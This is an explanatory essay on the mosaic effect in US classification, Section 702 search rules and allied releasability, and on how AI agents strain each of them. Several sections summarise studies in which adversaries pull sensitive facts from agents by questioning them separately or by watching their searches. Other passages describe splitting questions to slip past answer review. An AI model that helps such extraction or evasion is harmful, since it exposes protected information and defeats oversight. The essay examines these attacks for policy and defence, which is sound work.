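The Pentagon wants ACME, its automated classification software, to put the right marking on each record. Even if every marking is right, several harmless records can reveal a secret when someone reads them together, which is called the mosaic effect. When officials classify a set of records higher than any record in it for this reason, the set is called a compilation.

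### The rule

Section 1.7(e) of the 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not. The association must also meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, including that an official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

The order still appears to be in force. *Exemption 1*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to the secrecy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, names it as the current order on classification. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper complained that executive orders still govern almost everything about classification except nuclear weapons information.

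The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) gives the Pentagon's instructions for applying the rule. An official with original classification authority decides which combinations to classify and lists them in the classification guide, clearly enough for other staff to know what is classified, at what level and for how long. Section 1.7(e) mentions only unclassified records, but the manual also covers classified ones, which can rise to a higher level when someone combines them.

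Under the manual, a combination of records has to reveal something new to be classified, and officials should avoid classifying a collection merely for its size unless they can describe the damage disclosure would cause. The manual gives the example of a common circuit that controls frequencies. The circuit is unclassified and anyone can buy one, but the fact that a particular military product contains it may reveal something secret about the product.

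### When does the ship sail?

Suppose a navy supply office orders 30 days of food for 200 people and wants it delivered to a ship at Pier 4 on June 9. The port's berth schedule shows Pier 4 free from June 11. The crew's leave calendar shows that nobody may take leave from June 10 to July 10.

Each record could have an ordinary explanation on its own. The food might be a routine restock, the ship might be moving to a repair yard, and the crew might be preparing for an inspection. Together, the records make it very likely that the ship will sail on June 10 and stay at sea for about a month.

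Whether that is a secret depends on the ship. Knowing a warship's sailing date in advance could help an enemy follow it, so an official could describe the damage from disclosure. If the ship surveys fish stocks, probably nobody could, and the date would stay unclassified. The compilation rule would also not apply if the warship's food order included the note "for departure June 10", because the order would reveal the date by itself. The official would then have to classify the order.

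A folder with all three records might therefore be confidential even though no page in it is. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), an older manual still in use, requires anyone who extracts information from such a folder to consult the explanation on it and, if that isn't enough, to ask the originator. So a cook without a clearance could still get the food order.

### Why nobody can mark combinations in advance

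A guide can list the food order, the berth schedule and the leave calendar as a combination to protect, but it cannot list every combination that might matter. A collection of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,000 records contain 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. An official who took one minute to check each pair would need more than four years of full-time work. Checking the triples, which include the one that gives away the ship, would take almost 1,400 years. A collection ten times larger has about 100 times as many pairs and 1,000 times as many triples.

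Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions in fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, according to Harper's article. At that rate, the entire government would need eight and a half years to rule on every pair of records among one office's 1,000.

Most combinations reveal nothing important. A guide can also avoid listing many combinations by naming the conclusion to protect instead of the records that reveal it. For example, it could make any set of records confidential if it reveals a warship's sailing date before the ship leaves. That would cover fuel invoices and dental appointments that the guide's author never thought of. But someone still has to notice that the records reveal the date, and the author has to have thought of the conclusion. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness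 app Strava, a kind of record few guides would have listed, showed the outlines of military bases.

### The mosaic argument in court

Government lawyers have used the same reasoning to keep single records secret. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the NSA's interception of their international communications. A federal appeals court in Washington let the government refuse to say whether it had intercepted any, even under a program that congressional investigators had already described publicly. The judges compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. Confirming one interception might help a foreign government work out which channels the NSA was monitoring. Without that confirmation, the plaintiffs could not prove their claims.

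The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had asked for the names of the researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, a CIA research program on controlling human behavior. The Court let the CIA withhold even the institutions' names, because an informed observer who knew where a project took place could often deduce who had run it. The decision rested on a 1947 law that protected intelligence sources, so the argument also applies outside the classification order.

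David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) criticized how agencies used this argument. Pozen accepted that the theory is basically valid but objected that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove, and that they did so more aggressively after September 11. Almost any record might help someone who already has the right other records, and an agency doesn't have to name those other records. In 2003, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained after the attacks, partly because a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was going. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

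In the ship example, the navy could refuse to release the food order by itself by arguing that an enemy might have the other two records. A stricter judge would ask which records the enemy would need and how it could get them. Section 1.7(e) is already stricter than the argument in court, because it requires a particular association and damage that can be described. Pozen's critique therefore applies less to the compilation rule than to how lawyers use the general idea. But the rule can still serve the same purpose, because the order lets an agency classify a record after someone requests it, as long as the agency has never released the record, a senior official takes part, and the agency considers each document separately.

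The Pentagon may soon need the mosaic argument less often, because in July 2026 it asked Congress for the power to withhold unclassified records. Transparency advocates cited by CBS News say this power could greatly reduce public scrutiny of the department.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had pieced the article together from published material, interviews and factory tours. The government argued that it could restrict even public-domain information if someone had combined it into a form that would do serious and immediate harm.

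Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter that contained similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on the government's argument.

The case is a less clear test of the mosaic effect than its fame suggests, because Morland had talked to people who worked in the field and Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not public. But it does show that an injunction against one author achieves little when other people can do the same work.

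### What an AI agent does to the rule

For decades, the division of labor gave compilations some protection. The cook reads the food order, the harbor office keeps the berth schedule, and a personnel clerk handles leave records, so few people have a reason to look at all three.

An AI agent may look at all three records to answer an innocent question. Suppose a contractor asks when divers could inspect the ship's hull. The agent replies that they should come before June 10, because the ship will be away for a month starting that day. The contractor did not ask for the sailing date, and no official reviewed that combination of records.

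Ordinary access controls would not catch this, because they check each record separately, regardless of what the agent has already opened. If the contractor is allowed to see all three records, the agent passes all three checks.

Marking the answer correctly is just as hard. Derivative classification and Directive 505 both base the marking on the answer's source data, which fails here because all three sources are unclassified. The agent's answer would be marked unclassified too, and the contractor could forward it to anyone.

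If the guide lists sailing dates, software can compare the answer with the guide and flag it. If the guide doesn't list them, someone with original classification authority has to decide. The Department of Defense reserves such decisions for government officials, so contractors may not make them, and presumably neither may their AI agents. When staff believe they have produced something that needs classifying, the official has 30 days to decide, and everyone has to protect the information in the meantime. An agent that produced 50 doubtful answers a day could have 1,500 waiting before the first decision was due.

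The Department of Defense's 2025 manual includes a checklist on weaknesses for officials deciding what to classify, and one question is whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". An official can answer that for one weapon, but it is harder to answer for a supply office's entire shared drive.

### Experiments on inference from scattered text

Language models have been able to make such inferences for years. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer facts such as where each user lived and how much they earned. The best model, GPT-4, got up to 85% right on its first guess. Current models are far more capable, and agents can also search for missing information themselves.

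*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) most closely resembles the ship example. The experimenters divided data among several agents so that each agent's share was harmless alone but the shares together revealed a sensitive fact. An adversary then questioned the agents one by one and combined their answers. When the agents reasoned step by step before replying, they blocked about 39% of the attempts to learn the sensitive fact. When they also considered what the questioner might be trying to infer, they blocked up to 97%, but they became less helpful with harmless requests. Letting the agents pool what they knew and vote on whether to answer gave the best balance between protecting the fact and being helpful.

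The researchers had planted the sensitive facts, so they knew what an adversary might be looking for. An agency often doesn't know which conclusions in its files would be dangerous, so its agents would probably do worse than those in the study. The rates also can't be used to estimate how often real records combine into a secret.

An agent can also give away a secret through its searches. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), an agent answered research questions using a company's private data and web searches, while an adversary saw only the searches. Each search could look harmless, but the adversary could combine them to infer private facts about the company. If an agent planning our ship's voyage looked up fuel prices, tides and the June 24 weather for one foreign port, someone watching the searches could guess the ship's next stop. This risk applies mainly to agents on unclassified systems that can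 search the public web.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) applies the idea to people. In its example, a social media user posts an acceptance email from an academic conference, with the personal details hidden, and says it is for their first paper. Another of the user's posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform shows which city it came from. The conference's public list gives every paper's authors and their universities. An agent that combines the three sources can work out the user's university and narrow down who the user is, although no single source links the account to a name.

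### What each response costs

An agency could classify all the records at the highest level that any combination of them is likely to reach. The supply office, the port and the personnel clerk would then all work on SIPRNet, the secret-level network. This would protect the sailing date, but the caterer would need a clearance to read a food order. It would also add thousands of harmless records to those already overclassified. The Pentagon's manual discourages this approach unless an official can describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

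A less disruptive version leaves the original records in place and copies them to a secret network, where the agent works. The caterer keeps the food order, and only the agent's answers start out secret. But the contractor has to wait for someone to check and release each answer, even if the question was about paint.

Alternatively, the agency could let the agent work at the lower level and review its answers before users see them. The reviewer, whether a person or a program, has to know which conclusions are secret, and a list of those would be valuable to a spy. People who review hundreds of dull answers a day will probably stop reading them carefully. A user can also get around the review by asking three separate questions about food, berths and leave. To catch that, the reviewer would need a history of what each user has learned, and even this would miss three colleagues who each ask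 one question and share the answers.

The agency could also limit how much one agent may read, for example by using separate agents for supplies, the port and personnel. This makes an accidental combination less likely and limits what an attacker gets by taking over one agent. It does little against a user who can question all of them, which is what *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested. A stricter limit would depend on what the user or agent has already read. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed such a rule in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. Under this rule, an agent that had read the food order and the berth schedule would lose access to the leave calendar. But someone would have to know in advance which of the 166 million possible triples of records reveal a secret when combined.

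Reading limits also interfere most with intelligence analysis, which depends on combining records. In early 2000, officials could have identified Nawaf al Hazmi by matching NSA reports to a State Department visa file. A limit that keeps an agent from deducing a sailing date could also keep it from making a match like that.

*MosaicLeaks* tested a way to reduce leaks through an agent's searches without restricting what the agent reads. During training, a second model tried to infer private facts from the searches, and the agent lost reward for each search that made this easier. The same method might work for the agent's answers, but the trainers would need examples of what to protect.

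For most offices, the best start seems to be reviewing answers against a good guide and logging what each user has received. This should catch the conclusions that officials already know are dangerous, with a manageable burden. Copying everything to a higher network makes more sense for a large mixed store where nobody can say what an agent might find.

### When an adversary has the same pieces

A serious objection to all of these measures is that an adversary who can get the same records can combine them too, perhaps with an equally good AI model. Classifying the combination would then keep the sailing date from the navy's own contractors but not from the enemy. Wallin's worry about the Pentagon's classification pilot also assumes that adversaries can assemble secrets from harmless releases.

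The US military learned this during the Vietnam War. In 1966 and 1967, an investigation called Purple Dragon examined how the enemy kept learning of American bombing raids in advance. The warnings came partly from routine messages, such as flight plans sent to civilian air traffic controllers. The military had to change its routines, because classifying the conclusion that a raid was coming would have achieved nothing once the enemy had reached it.

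The objection is strongest when the pieces are public. In that case, the navy would do better to change the records, for example by ordering food on a fixed schedule whether or not a ship is about to leave. The objection is weaker for unclassified internal records. An adversary would have to steal the food order, the berth schedule and the leave calendar from three different offices, and might not know that they were worth stealing. An adversary who obtained an agent's answer would have the conclusion in one sentence, and could be more confident that it was right because it came from the navy's own files.

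Agencies could use agents to test whether outsiders could deduce a secret from public records. An agent with access only to those records could try to work out sailing dates, and the navy could then compare its guesses with the real ones. If the guesses were good, classifying the compilation would protect very little. Other laws would limit such a test where the records contain information about Americans. The results would also need strong protection, because an official could easily justify classifying a compilation of secrets that anyone can deduce from public records and the steps for deducing them.

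## Section 702 and what counts as a search when an AI does the searching

An AI agent that can work out a ship's sailing date from harmless records can work out facts about people in the same way. If the records are intercepted messages, some of those people will be Americans whom nobody was investigating. Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law FISA in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also receive the messages of Americans who are in contact with those foreigners. The law protects these Americans mainly through rules on searching the messages after collection, and those rules work best when a person types in a name.

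### How Americans' messages get in

Suppose the NSA suspects that a machine-parts dealer in Dubai is supplying a missile program. He is a foreigner outside the United States, so the NSA can target him if it reasonably expects his messages to contain foreign intelligence. It does not need evidence that he has committed a crime. A US email provider then has to hand over his messages. If the owner of a pump shop in Ohio has been writing to him about spare valves, the NSA gets her emails to him too.

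The agencies call this incidental collection. They may not target the shop owner, or target the dealer as a pretext for reading her mail, but they may keep and search what they collect about her, within limits.

Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants and the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the messages collected. It does not rule on individual targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, points out in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the NSA has refused to say how many Americans' communications it collects along with those of its targets.

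If the government wanted to wiretap the shop owner herself, a judge would first have to find probable cause. Nobody makes that finding under Section 702, which leaves much of the protection to the query, a search of messages an agency has already collected. The agencies' procedures define a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve raw material. A search for an American uses a term that identifies one, such as the shop owner's name or email address. Permanent residents and some companies count as Americans here. Whoever runs a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual reason to expect to find it, and choose terms that do not pull in too much else.

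### The FBI's rules and record

The FBI attracts the most concern because it also investigates ordinary crimes. It receives raw messages only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 these were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists some of the baseless searches FBI staff have run, including ones for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

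The FBI tightened its rules, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. An FBI employee who wants to search for the shop owner must now choose to include Section 702 data, which the system leaves out by default. The employee must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or an attorney before searching. The FBI must keep a record of the search term, and Justice Department lawyers must audit the search within 180 days. The act also bars searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence or to deal with a threat of death or serious injury.

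The official counts of searches for Americans are as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI: search terms used | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center: terms approved or used to search message contents | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA: searches of data about messages, such as who contacted whom | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. It counts distinct search terms, so a hundred searches for one email address count as one, while single searches for a person's name, phone number and two email addresses count as four. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts the FBI's count at 119,383 for 2022, so the count fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. It rose by about a third in 2025, an increase that ODNI calls slight.

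The FBI's compliance with the search standard also seems to have improved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (March 2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers reviewed 4,732 searches for Americans under the 2024 act and found that 31 broke the standard. Separate reviews of field divisions found errors in 0.9% of searches, although one division got 46 out of 396 wrong.

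ODNI attributes the low counts partly to "individual caution" among FBI staff. Congress wanted some of that caution, but it may also have prevented useful searches, and nobody can count those. Before September 11, caution about the wall between intelligence and criminal cases kept FBI staff from sharing information they were allowed to share.

### The filter function

The counts also leave out searches that the FBI's software did not treat as searches. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 of a filtering tool that let FBI staff access Americans' messages without following the new rules.

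According to the court's March 2025 opinion, a user of this "advanced filter function" picked an FBI case number or a targeted account from a drop-down menu or search bar. The system then listed the "participants" who had communicated with the target, and in at least one version showed how often each appeared. The user could select a participant and read that person's communications. In the Dubai case, an FBI employee could have picked the dealer's account, seen the shop owner's address with a 14 beside it, and clicked on it without having to type the owner's name, write down a reason or ask a supervisor.

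The Justice Department had to decide whether the click was a new query or only filtered the results of an earlier one. In February 2025 it told the court that the click was a query, because selecting a participant ran a new search of the raw data with that participant's account as the search term. Clicking on the shop owner's address therefore had the same effect as typing it.

By then it was hard to check users' past searches, because the department had no access to the historical data that would show which ones had followed the rules. It was still working with the FBI to find out what records existed. The FBI turned the tool off and promised to explain itself to the court before using it again. The Brennan Center concludes that the official count for 2024 is incomplete and that the true number is probably unknowable.

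The judge set out these facts and approved the program for another year, finding that "on balance" the agencies were likely to follow their procedures. The Justice Department had concluded that the filter ran queries, and the judge reported that conclusion without adding analysis.

Other automatic functions had gone wrong too. Standing alerts in an FBI system had marked intercepted messages, and the deletion software could treat any marked message as one that a person had reviewed and keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI could not tell afterwards which markings had come from the alerts. An AI agent that labels messages could cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

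### The March 2026 ruling

On March 17, 2026, the court approved the program for another year but objected to the agencies' filters. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* relays a New York Times report that the judge told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. The judge reportedly found that filtering the results of a search for a foreign target to show only one American's communications turns it into a search for the American. According to government talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained, the court found that the agencies' approach "could present deficiencies", and the government had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems.

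The Brennan Center adds, citing press reports, that the FBI had been using a second filter like the one it had shut down, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 counts for all three agencies are also incomplete.

The opinion is still secret. The 2024 act requires a declassification review of significant opinions within 180 days, which made the deadline for this one September 13. The government missed it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the government is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The public therefore knows about the ruling most relevant to AI tools only through leaks and talking points.

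### From a click to a prompt

If an AI agent that could read the raw messages replaced the drop-down menu, an FBI employee could ask it which of the dealer's contacts might be helping him evade export controls. The agent would read the messages, rank the contacts and write a paragraph about the shop owner in Ohio. The employee would get what the filter provides, plus a judgment about the shop owner, without entering or clicking on her name.

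Under the Justice Department's reasoning about the filter, the answer depends on what the software did. If the agent listed the dealer's contacts and then used the shop owner's address to fetch her messages, it searched for an American, and someone should have written down a reason and approved the search before it fetched them. If the agent instead read the dealer's whole mailbox in one pass, no search term identified her. The employee's question would still be a query and need a foreign intelligence purpose, but the extra rules for Americans might not apply.

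The March 2026 ruling, as reported, would close part of this gap, because its test is whether the results were narrowed to an American. A paragraph about one shop owner would meet that test. It is less clear whether the judge would say the same of a summary that mentions her in passing among thirty other contacts.

Patel stresses that a language model matches meaning rather than exact words. If someone asks it who is organizing a protest, it can find a person whose messages never use the word "protest". In her view, limits on looking up a particular American's messages do little if the model can read all the Americans' messages in the database.

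The yearly statistics would also leave out much of this. Suppose an agent answers one question by reading 10,000 messages, including some from 300 Americans, and describes five of those Americans in its answer. If it never used a term that identified an American, the official count of searches for Americans would not change. A count of the Americans it described would rise by five, and a count of those whose messages it opened would rise by 300.

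### Processing that is not a query

The FISA court has already approved some automated handling of raw messages. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, pieces together the relevant opinions. In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes any action that a machine initiates to identify, curate, label or organize raw messages. It does not include showing information to a person, or using it for investigation, analysis or prevention even if no person looks at it. The court accepted the exclusion because it thought the harm to privacy comes when someone inspects or uses the information.

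In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives but returns nothing until an analyst runs a query. The government has redacted the technical details. The Texas note infers that both agencies' systems probably resemble a search engine with a language model attached, which can index messages by meaning.

Under the NSA's definition, translating and labeling every new message overnight would count as processing, but showing an analyst a summary of the shop owner's emails would not, even if an agent did both. Nor would it be processing if the agent put her on a no-fly list without anyone reading her messages, which is close to an example the court used.

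Ranking is harder to classify. An agent could score everyone in the database overnight for possible links to smuggling without showing anyone the scores, which looks like processing. If an analyst asks for the ten highest scores in the morning, that request is a query, but it doesn't name an American, even if all ten people turn out to be Americans.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes "human observability" as the test. On this view, information is inert while it stays inside the machine, and legal scrutiny should increase when an action makes it observable, either by showing it to someone or by affecting the outside world. This test is sensible, and it would cover the agent's paragraph about the shop owner. But it gives little weight to the scoring, which determines whom the analyst looks at.

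The Texas note also argues that current AI probably cannot run queries by itself. The rules require a factual reason before each search, and according to the note, an AI system probably could not supply one without first looking at the protected data. This argument is weak because an agent with the dealer's case file could write a factual reason for searching for the shop owner before it opened any intercepted messages. The 2024 act is a stronger obstacle because it requires FBI personnel to provide the reason and a supervisor or attorney to approve it.

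Patel has nearly the opposite worry, that AI will supply too many reasons. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed messages about Americans after five years, but they can keep those with foreign intelligence value. A model could write justifications for keeping messages far faster than any official could check them, and the official's signature would become a formality. This seems the more realistic danger with current models, and it applies equally to reasons for searching.

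Masking has a similar weakness. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and a reader who wants the name has to request it and show a need to know. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025. An agent could sometimes work out a masked name by combining several reports, as in the compilation cases, without making a request or leaving an obvious record.

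Officials have published little about this. According to Patel, Congress has not addressed the use of AI on Section 702 data, and anything the FISA court has said about it is classified.

The FBI's rule for batch jobs, which run many searches at once under a common justification, may be the best existing model for searches by AI agents. An attorney must approve every batch job, whatever its size, and if even one term concerns an American, the FBI counts every search in the job as a search for an American. The FBI could treat each task it gives an agent the same way. It could also record whose messages the agent opens, as well as the terms it uses, and hold back any passage about an American until an employee has written a reason and a supervisor has approved it.

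The agent would have to recognize Americans for this to work, and an email address rarely shows its owner's nationality. People make mistakes too. In a report covering three months of 2024, the government counted 2,275 FBI searches for Americans and 56 searches that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American.

### Whether a judge should approve the search

The longest-running dispute over Section 702 is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's messages. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that the Fourth Amendment requires such a search to be reasonable in its own right, separately from the collection of the messages. The judges compared it to searching a phone that the police have lawfully seized, which usually requires a warrant. They also worried about how much stored material agencies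 could search long after collecting it.

The appeals court suggested that such searches might need warrants but left the decision to the trial court. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches in the case had violated the Fourth Amendment, though she did not exclude the evidence.

The FISA court takes the other side, asking whether the program as a whole is reasonable and relying on the limits on targeting, on keeping and sharing Americans' information, and on the purpose of each search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* agrees with the court, arguing that a phone can reveal someone's whole life, while Section 702 data contains only what the government collected through foreign intelligence targets. That distinction is fair when an analyst reads a few of the shop owner's emails, but it is less convincing when an AI agent can gather everything the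 database holds on her and combine it with other records.

The agencies object on practical grounds that warrants would slow investigations and keep analysts from following hunches. A warrant requires probable cause, and early in a case the search may be how investigators find out whether there is any. The FBI also searches for people it wants to protect and does not suspect of anything, such as the victims of foreign hackers. Searches of this kind accounted for 786 of its search terms in 2025, about a tenth. A law could allow many of them without a warrant if the victim consents. More than half of the terms, 3,934, concerned people the FBI was already investigating.

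The Brennan Center replies that the FBI and the Justice Department have shown they cannot police themselves. It wants the FBI to get a warrant, or an individual order from the FISA court, before accessing Americans' communications.

Requiring a judge's approval would create less work if the FBI needed it only to read what a search had found. About 28% of the FBI's searches for Americans in 2025 returned any Section 702 data, so it would have needed approval for at most about 2,100 terms, compared with 7,413 if it needed approval to search. Even 2,100 would be a lot of work, because the FISA court issued only 278 orders based on probable cause that year. The FBI might need fewer applications than that, though, because one could cover several terms for the same person.

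If a warrant rule applies only when someone enters an American's name, an agent that finds the shop owner without using her name could avoid the rule. Congress could therefore pass a warrant requirement that is strict for people typing searches but has little effect on agents. A rule that applies when someone gets access to an American's messages would cover any messages the agent shows or describes, however it found them.

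### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal had collapsed when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead ODNI temporarily.

Collection continues anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in effect remain valid until they expire, and in March 2026 the court approved the current ones for a year. Companies must still hand over messages, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Unless Congress acts, after March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or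 its agent, so it might not get one for the dealer in Dubai.

*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters of renewal want to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill before the new Congress takes office. They include Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposes renewal without major reforms. So do the groups in *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (Common Dreams, 2026), which want Congress to keep the extension out of must-pass bills. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, reports that negotiators had not settled the matter as of November 18.

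### Data collected under Executive Order 12333

A warrant requirement for Section 702 would not cover the messages collected under Executive Order 12333, which are probably far more numerous. The order, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of what US agencies collect outside the United States. It allows bulk collection, in which an agency takes a whole stream of data without choosing a target. Patel's example is an NSA program that recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Those recordings could have included Americans who phoned a hotel there.

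On paper, the rules for this data resemble those for Section 702. Agencies limit how long they keep unreviewed messages, mask Americans' names, control who has access and restrict the purposes of searches. But the executive branch writes and supervises the rules itself, and they differ from one agency to another. Patel reports that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for Americans, only a general requirement that its activities have a "valid purpose" and obey the law. Agencies also do not have to publish yearly counts of these searches.

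At least one automated system already uses the two kinds of data together. The FISA court's March 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that searched Section 702 messages using phone numbers, email addresses or other identifiers that the agency had selected under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that each search met the stricter Section 702 standard. The government argued that its internal policies made the two standards equivalent in practice, and that suspending the searches would seriously harm the NSA's work. The judge was not fully persuaded and demanded more information. An AI agent with access to both collections could continuously use names and numbers from one to search the other.

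Letting Section 702 expire could also push more surveillance outside the court's supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the government in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap the lapse would leave.

### Anthropic and bulk data on Americans

Agencies buy some of the personal information in question from data brokers, without a warrant, rather than collecting it through surveillance. These purchases include records of where people's phones have been. In early 2026, one of the main issues in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was whether the military could use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans. Anthropic supported using Claude for foreign intelligence but not for mass domestic surveillance.

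Anthropic was concerned that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. One person's location on one afternoon reveals little, and few agencies have the staff to follow millions of people by hand. An AI agent could turn the same records into an account of each person's job, friends, religion and politics. The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful purposes" is also partly justified, because otherwise an unelected company would decide which lawful intelligence work the government may do. But that position relies on the law already being clear, and the government can take a long time to decide whether its own software is running a search, as the filter cases show.

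A ban on mass domestic surveillance might also cover less than it seems to. Patel notes that the government doesn't count Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 programs as mass domestic surveillance, because they don't target Americans. On that reading, a contract could ban it and still let an agent read all the Americans' messages that those programs collect. OpenAI's own agreement excludes the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which is a cruder limit but doesn't depend on how "surveillance" or "query" is defined.

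## Coalition networks and what an AI agent may tell allies

A British officer may work in the same headquarters as Americans, hold a high British clearance and need the same report, but still have no right to read it. US officials must first decide the report's releasability, meaning which foreign governments, if any, may see it. AI agents complicate this decision because an agent can include information from a record meant only for Americans in its answer to an ally.

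### How a US record reaches an ally

The rules depend on the kind of record. The National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information, such as the range of a radar. Directive 403, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to March 2013, covers the intelligence agencies' reports.

Before military information is shared with another country, a foreign disclosure officer usually checks first whether an existing policy or precedent allows the Army, Navy or Air Force to share it. When nothing in the policy fits, a committee with members from the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the military has ten days to consider an exception, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors that deals mostly with arms sales.

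ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the text of Directive 403, lets agency heads and disclosure officials within each agency decide whether to share intelligence with foreign recipients. They must expect sharing to bring the United States an identifiable benefit, and judge that the recipient will probably protect the intelligence and not use it against US interests. In exceptional cases, they may share with a partner whose security is poor if the benefit outweighs the likely damage.

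The directive separates disclosure, which means showing a record without leaving a copy, from release, which means giving the recipient a copy to keep. An AI agent could make the two hard to tell apart. If the British officer can only read an answer on a screen, the agent has disclosed it, but if the system saves the conversation in the officer's account, the agent has presumably released it.

Markings on a record show these decisions. NOFORN means no foreign national may see it. REL TO, followed by country codes, names the countries that may have it, so a report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" can go to Britain but not to France. RELIDO lets a disclosure official at another agency decide whether to release a report without asking the agency that wrote it. The directive treats intelligence written since June 28, 2010 as RELIDO if it has no control marking.

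Some markings require the author's agency to approve sharing, which is a form of originator control. That agency should answer routine requests within seven working days. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing, and the requester can then suggest different wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

Agencies often reword a report for wider release in a version called a tearline. The name comes from a line on the page; readers could tear off the part below it and share it. Suppose a manager in a foreign port authority tells the CIA that four of the six missile launchers parked at the port are decoys, and that crews will load the two real ones onto a ship on Thursday. Few people would know the loading day, so repeating it could expose the manager. The tearline for Britain might therefore read, "Some of the launchers at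 the port are probably decoys." That would still be useful to Britain, though Britain wouldn't know when to watch the ship.

Under Directive 403, agencies are to separate releasable intelligence from the rest in this way when feasible, and to use restrictive markings as little as possible. Excess secrecy still keeps harmless records from allies, because marking a report NOFORN out of caution is easier than writing a tearline.

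### The Afghan Mission Network

In Afghanistan, allies had to fight together while each record needed its own release decision. By 2010 the NATO-led force there had well over 100,000 troops from 48 countries. A 2014 study for the US Army by RAND, a research institute, found that the force's regional commands and partners had been using four main networks: the Pentagon's SIPRNet, one for the wider US counterterrorism coalition, and two run by NATO.

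Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Collins, who managed information sharing for the force in 2009 and 2010, called the result "island architectures" in *Coalition Network Reports for Duty*. People had to move data from one network to another by hand, and some of it never arrived.

Suppose an American patrol found a bomb beside a road and reported it on SIPRNet, and a British convoy was due to use the road the next morning. Someone with a SIPRNet account had to realize that the British needed the report, confirm that they were allowed to have it, and copy it to a network they could read. Each step was reasonable, but if the steps took two days, the warning came too late for the convoy.

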